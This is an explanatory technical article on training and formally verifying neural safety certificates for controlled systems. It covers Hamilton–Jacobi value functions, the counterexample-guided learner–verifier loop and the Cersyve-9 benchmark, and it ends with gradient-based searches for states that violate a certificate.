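# Counterexample-guided training of neural safety certificates

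## Neural safety certificates and why training on samples is not enough

A neural safety certificate is a small neural network that identifies the states from which a controlled system, such as a robot or a car, will never break a safety rule. The network takes the system's state x (positions, speeds, angles) and returns one number, V(x). If V(x) is zero or below, the system stays safe from that state onwards, and if it is positive, the system may not. Engineers use the network as a safety filter. A fast or experimental controller runs the machine as long as the next state has a value of zero or below, and a backup controller takes over otherwise.

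Control theorists used certificates long before they trained neural networks to act as them. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a certificate as a proof that a system has a desired property. If a function obeys certain rules at every state, the property holds, and nobody has to simulate the system's whole future. But training adjusts a network on a finite sample of states, and a network that fits the sample well can still break the rules at other states. Researchers therefore follow ordinary training with a loop that searches for these states, retrains the network on them and repeats until a formal verifier finds none.

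### States that stay safe forever

Suppose time runs in steps and the controller is fixed, so that the state x at one step determines the next state, f(x). A constraint function h expresses the safety rule, with h(x) ≤ 0 when the state obeys it. For a robot that must avoid a round obstacle, h can be the obstacle's radius minus the robot's distance from the obstacle's centre.

A state that obeys the rule now may still lead to a violation later. One example is the double integrator, a mass that slides along a line between two bounds while a controller sets its acceleration. When the mass is just inside a bound and moving toward it, the controller can stop it in time if it is slow but not if it is fast, because braking force is limited. Yet h is the same in both cases. Whether a state stays safe therefore depends on both position and velocity.

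A feasible region is a set of states that all obey the constraint and from which the controlled system never leaves the set. Checking this directly would mean following every trajectory forever. Two conditions on a single step are enough:

- Constraint satisfaction: every state x in the set has h(x) ≤ 0.
- Forward invariance: for every state x in the set, the next state f(x) is also in the set.

If both conditions hold and the system starts inside the set, then by forward invariance the next state is also in the set, and by induction so is every later state. Constraint satisfaction then gives h ≤ 0 at every step. Both conditions are also necessary for a set to be a feasible region, because a set without constraint satisfaction contains a state that already violates the constraint, and a set without forward invariance contains a state from which the system leaves the set in one step.

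In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) require a trained network to meet these two conditions. Their definition of a feasible region requires only that every trajectory starting in the set obey the constraint forever. This is slightly too weak for the theorem, because a set containing a single safe state would qualify even if that state's successor were safe but outside the set. Requiring that the system never leave the set fixes this.

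For a certificate V, the set in question consists of the states with V(x) ≤ 0, which is called the certified set or the zero-sublevel set. The conditions become:

V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ 0

A state where either implication fails is a counterexample, or violating state. The certified set is only a candidate until someone proves that there are none. Even an empty set satisfies both conditions, so a useful certificate must also cover a good share of the states that are truly safe.

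### The Hamilton–Jacobi value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, supplies a function whose certified set is as large as it can be. It defines the value of a state as the worst constraint value along the trajectory that starts there:

V(x) = max over all t ≥ 0 of h(xₜ), where x₀ = x

If the worst value is zero or below, the system never breaks the rule. The certified set therefore contains exactly the states that stay safe forever. It meets constraint satisfaction because h(x) is itself one of the numbers in the maximum. It meets forward invariance because the trajectory from f(x) is the trajectory from x with its first state removed, and removing a number cannot raise a maximum. Separating the first state from the rest gives a recursion:

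V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}

The traditional way to compute V is to solve the equation on a grid of states, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 81 points per axis for a problem with three variables, or about 530,000 points. With six variables, the same spacing would require about 280 billion. A neural network can learn V without a grid by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of the equation at sampled states.

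However, the plain recursion is a poor training target because it has many solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that certain constants solve it. In the sign convention used above, any constant larger than every value of h is a solution, and it marks every state as unsafe. The right-hand side is not a contraction mapping, which is an operation that brings any two functions closer by a fixed factor each time it is applied.

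Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repaired this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(f(x))}

If two candidate functions differ by at most d at every point, the right-hand sides they produce differ by at most γd. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side therefore leads to the same solution from any starting function. In *λ-Reachability* (2026), γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value function.

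The main term of the pre-training loss of Yang and colleagues is the mean squared difference between the two sides over N sampled states:

L = (1/N) Σ [V(xᵢ) − (1 − γ)h(xᵢ) − γ max{h(xᵢ), V(f(xᵢ))}]²

They drew the states uniformly from the state space, set γ to 0.9 and trained for 100,000 iterations on batches of 256 states. Their value networks are tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

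### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A control barrier function limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the certified set. In discrete time, a common form of the condition is V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − α)V(x), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a state of value −1 must have a successor of value −0.9 or lower, so the system can lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. The condition implies forward invariance. Where it also holds outside the set, it moves the system back towards safety. The word "control" refers to the version in which the controller is not yet fixed and some permitted control input must satisfy the inequality at each state.

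A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point. Abate compares the function to stored energy, because it has its minimum at the resting point and falls along every trajectory in a neighbourhood of that point. The system therefore cannot leave a set of the form V(x) ≤ c that lies within this neighbourhood. Such a set also serves as a safety certificate if c is small enough that every state in it obeys h(x) ≤ 0. Subtracting c from V then gives safe states values of zero or below, as is the convention. Requiring the value to fall steadily is stricter than requiring forward invariance, which allows the value to rise as long as it does not pass zero.

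Barrier and Lyapunov functions satisfy inequalities, and many functions can satisfy the same inequality. The Hamilton–Jacobi value function solves an equation, which gives training a definite target. This difference matters less for safety, because the certified set must meet the same two conditions in each case. No trained network solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation exactly, but a network can meet both conditions without doing so.

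### Why the pre-trained set is usually invalid

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why a pre-trained value network tends to fail the test. The first is approximation error, since the network has a limited number of neurons and training states and does not solve the discounted equation exactly. The second is the discount, which would make the certified set too large even if the network solved the equation exactly.

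Discounting can make an unsafe state count as safe. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a state x has h(x) = −1, but its successor violates the constraint with h = 0.1 and the system stays there. The successor has the value 0.1, so the discounted value of x is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01, and x counts as safe one step before the violation. The undiscounted value is 0.1, which is correct. If the system has a margin a for k steps and then reaches a state of value b, the discounted value at the start is γᵏb − (1 − γᵏ)a. When a and b are equal and γ is 0.9, the starting state counts as safe even if the violation is only seven steps away. With γ = 0.999999, this happens only if the violation is almost 700,000 steps away or more. Akametalu and colleagues proved that a closely related form of discounting causes the same kind of distortion.

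The discount can break only one of the two conditions, forward invariance. The right-hand side of the discounted equation is never smaller than h(x), so every state where an exact solution has V(x) ≤ 0 also has h(x) ≤ 0. A loss of forward invariance fits what Yang and colleagues saw on the double integrator, where the pre-trained set was larger than the true one and contained many states near its boundary from which the system left the set in a single step. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) likewise directs its search at violations of forward invariance.

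Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the distortion but weakens the error bound. By a standard result on contraction mappings, which Akametalu and colleagues restate, a candidate's distance from the exact discounted solution is at most its worst mismatch in the equation divided by 1 − γ. This multiplies the mismatch by ten at γ = 0.9 and by a million at γ = 0.999999, where the bound is of little practical use. Two recent methods are intended to avoid this trade-off. *Contract2Reach* (2026) obtains a contraction from the discretization of the undiscounted problem, and *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a discounted equation whose solution keeps the original set. Either would remove the bias from the discount, although a network would still only approximate the solution.

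### What a small average loss leaves open

The bound just described uses the worst mismatch over all states, but training minimizes an average over samples, which can be small even when the worst mismatch is large. In a state space with six variables, a box one tenth as wide as the space along each axis fills a millionth of the volume. If the mismatch is 1 inside that box and zero elsewhere, the mean squared loss is 0.000001. About 26 of the 25.6 million states that Yang and colleagues drew in pre-training would land in such a box. If the box were a hundredth as wide as the space along each axis, almost certainly none would.

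A small network is unlikely to produce a lone spike of that sort, but it can fail without one. Only the sign of V decides whether a state belongs to the certified set. Near the boundary the true value is close to zero, so an error of 0.001 is enough to misclassify an unsafe state as safe.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* that a small average mismatch does not always guarantee an accurate solution. They studied the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, a relative of the equation above that describes optimal control under random noise. For some equations of this type with eight or more state variables, a function can have an arbitrarily small mean squared mismatch and still be arbitrarily far from the true solution. Their remedy was to train on the states with the worst mismatch. The result covers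 continuous time and a cost that adds up along the way, so it does not apply directly to the recursion with a maximum, but it does show that a small average mismatch can be misleading even without unlucky sampling. Worst-case guarantees are possible on small problems such as the double integrator, for which *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a formal proof of a uniform error bound for a learned value function.

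Givens and colleagues showed that a network with a low average error rate can still allow accidents. They tested DeepReach, which trains a value network over a fixed time horizon without a discount, so its errors come from approximation alone. In a pursuit between two aircraft, the network misclassified about 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe in a version with three state variables, and 1.2% in a version with six. The researchers then used the network as a safety filter, starting from states they had verified to be safe. Depending on the version and the pursuer, the aircraft collided in 3.4% to 9.8% of runs, compared with 14% to 21.5% without a filter. This kind of filter intervenes only when the value reaches zero, so it lets the aircraft reach the boundary of the safe set, where the misclassified states lay. The evasive manoeuvre, which the filter computes from the slope of the same network,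 may also have caused some of the collisions.

### The Robot Dog case

An unverified value network has also run on a physical machine. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a controller for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, that reached 3.1 metres per second among obstacles. One policy ran fast, another steered the robot out of danger, and the output of a value network determined which policy was used. The researchers trained the network on 200,000 simulated runs of the fast policy. A value of zero or below was meant to indicate that this policy would reach its goal without a collision. They set the switching threshold at −0.05 instead of zero to compensate for learning errors.

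In simulation, the filter cut collisions from 21.7% of runs to 5.7%. On the real robot, 9 or 10 out of 10 runs succeeded at each of three test sites. The simulated collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1. This rate does not measure the network's errors alone, because the recovery policy can also fail.

Yang and colleagues examined the value function directly, on a version of their Robot Dog task reduced to five state variables that give the robot's speed and the positions of the goal and the obstacle. They trained one value network by the method of He and colleagues and another with verification, and compared the two on a trajectory that ended by violating the constraint. The unverified network gave the starting state a negative value, which means "safe", but the value became positive along the trajectory. The system had left the certified set it started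 in, so the set was not forward invariant. The verified network gave positive values along the whole trajectory, and its certified set still covered 87% of the truly safe states.

Yang and colleagues picked this starting state because it led to a violation, so the comparison doesn't show how common such states are, though one is enough to refute a claim about every state. The discount probably did not cause the error. He and colleagues used γ = 0.999999, and in their version of the equation, which includes reaching the goal, discounting makes the certified set smaller. If the retrained network kept that equation, an exact solution could not have classified the starting state as safe, so approximation error is the more likely cause.

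## How the training loop works

Researchers repair a faulty certificate with two programs, a learner and a verifier, that take turns. The learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions on a finite list of states, and the verifier then checks every state in the domain. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that state is added to the list and the learner starts again. Computer scientists developed this scheme, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), to write programs, and control theorists later adopted it.

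### Origins in program synthesis

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced the scheme in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006). A programmer writes a "sketch", which is a program with some constants left blank, and a slow reference version that is easy to get right. The computer has to fill in the blanks so that the two versions agree on every input. If P is the reference version, S the sketch, c the missing constants and x the input, the task is:

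find c such that, for all x, S(x, c) = P(x)

The hard part is "for all x", because a program that reads 32 bits has over four billion possible inputs. Solar-Lezama and colleagues divided the work between two SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. One solver looks for constants that work on the inputs collected so far, starting with a single random input. The other looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong and adds it to the collection.

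*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes the method under the name CEGIS and gives a small example. The solver must fill in the blank in x × ?? with a constant so that the result always equals x + x. Suppose the first input is 0. Every constant works, and the solver might choose 5. The verifier could then return x = 1, where the result should be 2 but is 5. Only the constant 2 fits both inputs, and the verifier finds no input on which it fails, so two inputs are enough to find a constant that works for all of them.

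Solar-Lezama's empirical hypothesis is that, for most sketches, a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases. Some sketches can be constructed to force the loop through every input, but the practical results were good. In the 2006 experiments, the solvers filled in a lookup table of 32,768 unknown bits for the AES cipher in 655 rounds and about an hour, although the cipher's input block alone has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word has 65,536 inputs and took 21 rounds. Solar-Lezama and colleagues observed that the number of rounds grew with the number of unknown bits, not the number of inputs.

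Finding a certificate is a problem of the same form, in which the unknowns are the network's weights and the two conditions must hold for all states x. There are infinitely many states, but the small value networks of Yang and colleagues have only about 1,200 or 1,300 weights each, so the observation about rounds is encouraging.

However, the move to neural certificates loses two features of the original method. First, the loop is no longer guaranteed to end. A program with m input bits has 2ᵐ inputs, so the verifier must eventually run out of new counterexamples, but a continuous state space has infinitely many states. Second, the learner is no longer exact. A SAT solver either finds constants that fit all the collected inputs or proves that none exist, while gradient descent on a network's weights guarantees neither outcome. Abate calls pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier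 "admittedly unintuitive", but reports that it works on many different problems.

### The first verified neural certificates

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to Lyapunov functions in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*. Time is continuous, and the function V must be positive and falling everywhere except at the resting point. The verifier is an SMT solver, which can decide whether a formula about real numbers has a solution. It searches for a state that breaks either condition. If it proves that there is no such state, the certificate is valid. Chang, Roohi and Gao had applied the scheme to Lyapunov functions a year earlier while also training a controller, but their proof left out a neighbourhood of the resting point.

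Their worked example is a system with two state variables whose rates of change are −x + xy and −y. They set out to prove that it is stable within a circle of radius 100. The network has two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so V is a sum of two squares with four weights to learn. The loop took three rounds:

1. The learner fitted the four weights to a random sample of states. The verifier found a state at which V did not fall.
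2. The learner retrained on the sample plus this state. The new V satisfied the conditions on all of them, but the verifier found a different state at which it failed.
3. The learner retrained with both counterexamples, and the verifier proved that no others existed.

A hand calculation shows how random samples can miss such states. For the simpler candidate V = x² + ky², the rate of change is 2x²(y − 1) − 2ky², which is negative throughout the circle only if k is above about 2,500. If training stops at k = 2,000, the condition fails only in two slivers near y = 2, at the left and right edges of the circle. Together they fill about 0.1% of its area, so a few hundred random states could easily miss both.

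Abate and colleagues found that adding one or two counterexamples at a time could make the learner overfit to them. The verifier then returned a long series of counterexamples close to one another. The researchers therefore added 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. Not all of these points violate a condition, but they give the learner more information about the area. The researchers could not guarantee that the loop would end, and stopped it after 100 rounds.

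The same group soon applied the method to safety. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) trained networks to separate a set of starting states from a set of unsafe states. The network B must be zero or below on the first set and positive on the second, and it must not increase along trajectories where B = 0, so that no trajectory can cross into the region where B is positive. The verifier checks the third condition, which is the slowest, only after the first two hold, so it rejects poor candidates quickly.

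Peruffo and colleagues also made each counterexample more informative by scattering points around it and moving them along the gradient towards a larger violation. This takes very little time because a network's gradient is quick to compute. In eight case studies, training started from 500 or 1,000 samples and took between one and eight rounds. An earlier method, which trained on a uniform sample and ran the verifier only at the end, had used between 65,000 and 2.1 million samples on the four problems where they compared the two methods.

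Their largest system had eight state variables and needed only two rounds, but it was easier than its size suggests because its dynamics were linear. The network had two neurons with a linear activation, so the certificate was a flat boundary between the two sets. The group later built the method into a software tool called Fossil. Its second version, *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), also accepts discrete-time systems.

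### The three-stage loop

In these early loops, every batch of new states began with a call to the verifier. This is affordable when a few rounds are enough. Yang and colleagues wanted certificates for systems with up to six state variables, and they found that a pre-trained value network usually has a large number of counterexamples, while each verifier call returns only one. They added a stage between pre-training and verification, in which a fast gradient search finds counterexamples in batches. Their procedure can be written as follows, with D as the store of counterexamples and "quiet" as a count of iterations in which the search has found nothing:

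```
STAGE 1: PRE-TRAINING
train V on the discounted equation at random states
D = empty;  quiet = 0

repeat, up to 100,000 times:

    STAGE 2: ADVERSARIAL SEARCH
    search for violating states from a batch of starting states
    if the search finds any:
        add them to D;  quiet = 0
    otherwise:
        quiet = quiet + 1

    STAGE 3: VERIFICATION
    if quiet has reached its limit:
        run the formal verifier on both conditions
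        if it proves both:
            return V as a verified certificate
        if it finds a counterexample:
            add it to D;  quiet = 0

    FINE-TUNING
    update the weights of V on counterexamples drawn from D

report failure
```

After pre-training, which happens once, the loop alternates between the second stage, search, and the third, verification. Both stages add counterexamples to the same store, and the same weight update handles them. The update raises V at the stored states, or lowers it at their successors, until the stored states no longer violate a condition. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop returns to the search.

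A stored state that violated a condition a thousand updates ago may no longer do so. Clement and colleagues, who use a loop with the same structure, therefore recheck the stored states against the current certificate and update only on those that still violate a condition. In their version, any update resets the count of quiet iterations to zero.

The second stage saves a lot of time. Yang and colleagues start each search from 1,000 states and take ten gradient steps, so a single iteration can return hundreds of counterexamples. On their Cart Pole task, an iteration took an average of 0.035 seconds, including the weight update. The final verifier call took 171.5 seconds, about as long as 4,900 iterations. A verifier call that finds a counterexample can stop early and may take less time, but it adds only one state to the store.

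However, the search cannot prove that no counterexamples remain. It follows gradients from a limited number of starting points, so it may find nothing even when counterexamples exist. This happened repeatedly on the Robot Arm task, the largest that Yang and colleagues tried. In the early iterations, the search quickly found many counterexamples, which let the loop remove most of the violations. After about 10,000 iterations it found hardly any, and the loop began to call the slower verifier frequently. From then on, most of the new counterexamples came from the verifier, a few at a time.

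### An example in one dimension

A system with a single state variable is simple enough to follow by hand. Let x be the distance of an object from the centre of a track, with negative values to the left. At each step the distance grows by half, and the controller pushes the object back by up to 1:

f(x) = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1)

Here clip(x, −1, 1) is x limited to the range from −1 to 1. To be safe, the object must stay within 3 units of the centre, so h(x) = |x| − 3.

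At |x| = 2, the distance would grow by 1, which is the most the controller can cancel. Closer in, the controller more than cancels the growth, so the object moves towards the centre. Further out, the object moves away and eventually passes 3. The largest safe set is therefore |x| ≤ 2.

The certificate V(x) = |x| − b has one adjustable number, b, and its certified set is |x| ≤ b. If pre-training produces b = 2.5, constraint satisfaction holds because 2.5 is less than 3, but forward invariance does not. For example, x = 2.4 is in the set, but the next state is 1.5 × 2.4 − 1 = 2.6, which is outside it. In general, a state in the set violates forward invariance when 1.5|x| − 1 > b, which means |x| > (b + 1)/1.5. For b = 2.5, the violating states are those with 2.333 < |x| ≤ 2.5.

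Reducing b to 2.333, the lower end of this range, removes every existing counterexample but creates new ones. The state x = 2.3 previously satisfied the condition because its successor, 2.45, was still in the set. Now 2.45 is outside, so 2.3 violates the condition. A one-step condition detects only states that leave the set immediately, so each cut creates new counterexamples among the remaining states whose successors it removed.

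The layers get thinner. If the new value of b is (b + 1)/1.5, its distance from 2 is (b + 1)/1.5 − 2 = (b − 2)/1.5, or two-thirds of the old distance. The successive values 2.5, 2.333, 2.222, 2.148, 2.099 and so on approach 2 but never reach it, so the loop never produces a valid certificate, even though the search is perfect and the learner removes every counterexample it receives.

Cutting slightly deeper solves the problem. Suppose that each round reduces b by a further 0.05:

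| Round | b at the start | Violating states have \|x\| above | b after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | 2.333 | 2.283 |
| 2 | 2.283 | 2.189 | 2.139 |
| 3 | 2.139 | 2.093 | 2.043 |
| 4 | 2.043 | 2.028 | 1.978 |

After four rounds, b is about 1.978. Any violating state would now have |x| above 1.986, and the set contains no such state, so the certificate is valid. The extra cut removes little of the safe set, because the last round starts with b above 2 and so cannot leave b below 1.95. A larger margin ends the loop sooner but loses more of the safe set. With a margin of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the loop takes two rounds, but b falls to 1.889. With 0.01, it takes eight rounds and b ends at 1.991.

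The number of rounds also depends on which counterexample the search returns. The table assumes that the learner knows the whole range of violating states. A search for the largest violation would return |x| = b, the outermost state in the set, because its successor is the furthest away. If the learner then lowered b by only 0.05 each round, it would need ten rounds to get from 2.5 to 2.

Even b = 2, the correct value, would fail the verifier that Yang and colleagues use. The state x = 2 is its own successor, so V is zero before and after the step. This satisfies the conditions, but the verifier's solver cannot handle strict inequalities, so it treats a successor value of exactly zero as a violation. Rounding in the solver has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can usually avoid the problem by shrinking the set slightly.

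A real network has over a thousand weights in place of b, and an update that corrects V at one state also changes V at others. Training may then cut the set too far or bring back violations it had already removed. Neither can happen in the example, where b only decreases and the search finds every violation.

### The Cersyve-9 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested their loop on nine control tasks, which they published as a benchmark called Cersyve-9. The name comes from "certificate synthesis and verification".

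| Task | State variables | Safety rule | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2: position and velocity | Position stays within bounds | Linear |
| Pendulum | 2: angle and its rate | Angle stays within bounds | Nonlinear |
| Unicycle | 3: speed and obstacle position | No collision with a round obstacle | Nonlinear |
| Lane Keep | 4: sideways position, heading and their rates | Position and heading stay within bounds | Linear |
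| Quadrotor | 4: height, roll angle and their rates | Height and roll angle stay within bounds | Nonlinear |
| Cart Pole | 4: cart position, pole angle and their rates | Position and angle stay within bounds | Nonlinear |
| Point Mass | 4: two velocities and obstacle position | No collision with a round obstacle | Nonlinear |
| Robot Dog | 5: speed, goal position and obstacle position | No collision with a round obstacle | Nonlinear |
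| Robot Arm | 6: three joint angles and their rates | Arm does not reach a wall in front of it | Linear |

Each task has a fixed controller. Robot Dog uses a neural network, and the other tasks use a linear rule with limits on the control input. The verifier can handle only piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and nonlinear safety rules with small ReLU networks fitted to data. The proofs apply to these networks, which differ somewhat from the original equations.

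Earlier benchmarks for neural network verifiers mostly covered problems such as checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer for all small changes to a particular picture. A safety certificate has far fewer inputs, but its conditions must hold over the entire state space, and they involve the dynamics and the controller as well as the certificate. Developers of verifiers now work on these problems too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Cersyve benchmark, with both a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate to check. Clement and colleagues reused the Pendulum, Unicycle, Cart Pole and Robot Arm tasks and added RoboRacer, in which a one-tenth-scale car must avoid obstacles.

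### Measuring cost and quality

A fine-tuning iteration is one pass through the loop above, with one search and one update of the weights. It is much smaller than a round in the work of Abate and colleagues, where the learner retrains on the whole list of states before the verifier runs again. On the Unicycle task, the verifier ran only once, after 6,900 iterations. The three rounds in the Lyapunov example therefore cannot be compared with the thousands of iterations that Yang and colleagues report.

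The same number of iterations can also take different amounts of time, because some searches are slower than others. Yang and colleagues compared two search methods on the Double Integrator. Both took 1,200 iterations, but one took 28.5 seconds and the other 50.1 seconds.

The number of verifier calls measures how well the search for counterexamples works. In a successful run, every call except the last finds a counterexample that the search missed, so in a run with 15 calls the search stopped too early 14 times. Yang and colleagues include the time for failed calls in the fine-tuning time and report the time for the final, successful call as verification time.

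These figures describe cost. For quality, Yang and colleagues use the true feasible rate (TFR), the share of truly safe states that the certificate includes:

TFR = (number of safe states with V(x) ≤ 0) / (number of safe states)

They estimate it by simulating 100 steps from each of a set of randomly sampled states and counting a state as safe if the simulation never violates the constraint. Clement and colleagues do the same with 100,000 states. If half of these are safe, the standard error from sampling is at most about 0.2 percentage points. In the one-dimensional example, the final certificate covers 1.978 out of 2 on each side of the centre, so its exact TFR is 0.989.

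A high TFR does not show that a certificate is valid, because the formula ignores unsafe states. A network that outputs −1 everywhere has a TFR of 1, but it classifies every state as safe. TFR is informative only for a verified certificate, where it measures how much of the safe set remains after the cuts. The limit of 100 steps can also distort it slightly. A state that first violates the constraint at step 150 counts as safe, so a valid certificate that correctly excludes it gets a lower TFR.

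## Finding violating states with gradients

The search stage must find violating states with little computation, thousands of times, while the certificate keeps changing. Gradients make this possible because the certificate V, the dynamics f and the constraint function h are all networks or simple formulas, so a computer can quickly calculate which way to move a state to increase a given quantity fastest. But a violating state must meet two requirements at once, and near the edge of the certified set, a step that helps meet one usually makes the other harder to meet.

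### The two search problems

Each of the two conditions gives a search problem. For constraint satisfaction, it is:

maximize h(x) subject to V(x) ≤ 0

For forward invariance, it is:

maximize V(f(x)) subject to V(x) ≤ 0

In both problems, x must also stay inside the box of states that the certificate covers. If the maximum in either problem is positive, the certificate fails the corresponding condition.

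Yang and colleagues point out that the search does not have to solve either problem to optimality. Any state with V(x) ≤ 0 and a positive objective is a counterexample, even if it is not the worst one. This helps because both problems are non-convex, so a gradient method may stop at a local maximum. The search also cannot produce false positives, since evaluating V(x), h(x) and V(f(x)) at a suspected state shows whether it is a counterexample.

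### Why standard PGD does not work

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to attack image classifiers with small changes to a picture. Each iteration takes a step along the gradient and then projects the result to the nearest permitted point. In a maximization problem, the steps go uphill despite the name. Projecting onto a box is easy because each variable can be clipped separately. If a position must lie between −4 and 4, a step to 4.3 is clipped to 4.

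Projecting onto the certified set, where V(x) ≤ 0, is harder. A neural network's certified set can have dents, holes and separate pieces, so finding the nearest point in it is a non-convex problem. If PGD ignores the constraint, it can return states that are outside the certified set and therefore not counterexamples. In the one-dimensional example with b = 2.5, V(f(x)) keeps rising as the object moves outwards, so PGD on the box from −4 to 4 can end at x = 4. The next state, 5, is far outside the certified set, but x = 4 is not a counterexample because it is far outside the set too.

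One way out is to merge the constraint with the objective. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, turn if-then conditions into a single number built from minima and maxima. For forward invariance, an equivalent score is:

s(x) = min{−V(x), V(f(x))}

The objective s is positive only if x is inside the certified set and its successor is outside, so PGD can maximize s with the box as its only constraint. In the one-dimensional example, s is −1.5 at x = 4 and −0.5 at x = 2, and it peaks at 0.1 when x = 2.4.

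The drawback of using a minimum is that its gradient comes only from the smaller term, so the search alternates between steps that move the state into the set and steps that push its successor out. Near the edge of the set, these two directions are almost opposite, for reasons explained below, so successive steps can largely cancel. Junnarkar and colleagues use their score to train a controller and a certificate together, and they still run a formal verifier afterwards. Yang and colleagues instead compared three searches that treat V(x) ≤ 0 as a separate constraint.

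### PGD with backtracking

The simplest of the three never leaves the certified set. It starts from a random state inside the set and repeats three steps:

1. Compute g, the unit vector along which the objective rises fastest.
2. Try a step of length a along g and clip the result to the box.
3. If V is zero or below at the new state, accept it. Otherwise shorten the step by a factor η, which is less than 1, and try again.

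As a formula:

x_new = clip(x + a ηˢ g), where s is the smallest number of cuts that gives V(x_new) ≤ 0

Yang and colleagues set a to 0.1 and allowed up to 20 backtracking steps.

The method works until the state comes close to the edge of the certified set, where g points almost straight at the boundary. For forward invariance, the chain rule shows why:

∇[V(f(x))] = J(x)ᵀ ∇V(f(x))

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Because a single time step is short, f(x) is close to x and J(x) is close to the identity matrix, so the right-hand side is close to ∇V(x). If V is a ReLU network, it is piecewise linear, so ∇V is the same at x and f(x) when both lie on the same linear piece.

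The double integrator shows how small the difference can be. Suppose the time step is 0.1 seconds, the controller is at its acceleration limit and ∇V points along (1, 1), with position first and velocity second. The gradient of V(f(x)) then points along (1, 1.1), less than three degrees away. Since ∇V is perpendicular to the boundary V = 0, the direction that raises V(f(x)) fastest is almost the direction that leaves the certified set fastest. The search for violations of constraint satisfaction has the same problem when the boundary of the certified set lies on or near the boundary of the region allowed by the safety rule.

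Yang and colleagues argue that the stall matters because violating states are sparse, even though they lie near the boundary. A search that starts at random reaches the boundary at a more or less random place, and then has to move along it to find a violation.

For example, suppose the boundary is a horizontal line with the certified set below it, and g leans about six degrees to the right of vertical, so that g = (0.1, 0.995). The search starts 0.01 below the line, with a = 0.1 and η = 0.8. It shortens the first step 11 times and ends up about 0.0015 below the line. It shortens the second step 19 times. The third step would have to be shortened 39 times, which is over the limit, so the search is stuck. It has moved only 0.001 to the right and will miss any violating states 0.3 further along.

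### Projected boundary search

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, search for violating states on the boundary of the safe set. Checking the boundary is enough because their certificate is for continuous time, where a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave the set. At every boundary state, some permitted control input must stop the certificate's value from rising.

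The objective is the rate at which the value changes under the best permitted input. If this rate is positive, even the best input cannot keep the system in the set. Liu and colleagues call this saturation, because the controller would need more force than it has. The rate is linear in the input and the permitted inputs form a polytope, so the best input is always at one of the polytope's few corners, and a computer can find it by comparing them.

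Each search has four steps:

1. Find starting states on the boundary. The program picks a random state inside the set and a second state near it, and keeps the point where the line between them crosses the boundary, if it does.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective and remove the part perpendicular to the boundary. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, this leaves g − (g·n)n.
3. Take a step along what remains.
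4. Return to the boundary, since a straight step along a curved surface ends slightly off it. Gradient descent on the absolute value of the function that defines the boundary does this approximately.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The search cannot stall the way backtracking does, because it removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set.

In discrete time, the system can jump from the interior of the set to the outside, so violating states can lie in the interior as well as on the boundary. In the one-dimensional example, they were all the states with 2.333 < |x| ≤ 2.5. Yang and colleagues argue that a discrete-time search needs to be near the boundary only at the end, and that returning to it after every step is wasted effort. A search confined to the boundary also cannot find violating states deeper inside the set.

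### Boundary-guided backtracking

Yang and colleagues designed a third method, which starts inside the set and backtracks. When a trial step leaves the set, the method shortens the step and also turns it towards the boundary's tangent.

Let g be the unit vector along which the objective rises fastest, and n the unit vector along which V rises fastest. The method computes a third unit vector, b:

b = b̂ / ‖b̂‖, where b̂ = (g·n)g − n

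This vector lies in the plane of g and n. It is perpendicular to g, because g·b̂ = (g·n) − (g·n) = 0. It also points back into the certified set, because n·b̂ = (g·n)² − 1, which is negative unless g and n are parallel. For a short distance, then, moving along b lowers V and leaves the objective unchanged. After s failed attempts, the next trial is:

x_new = clip(x + a η_lˢ [η_aˢ g + (1 − η_aˢ) b])

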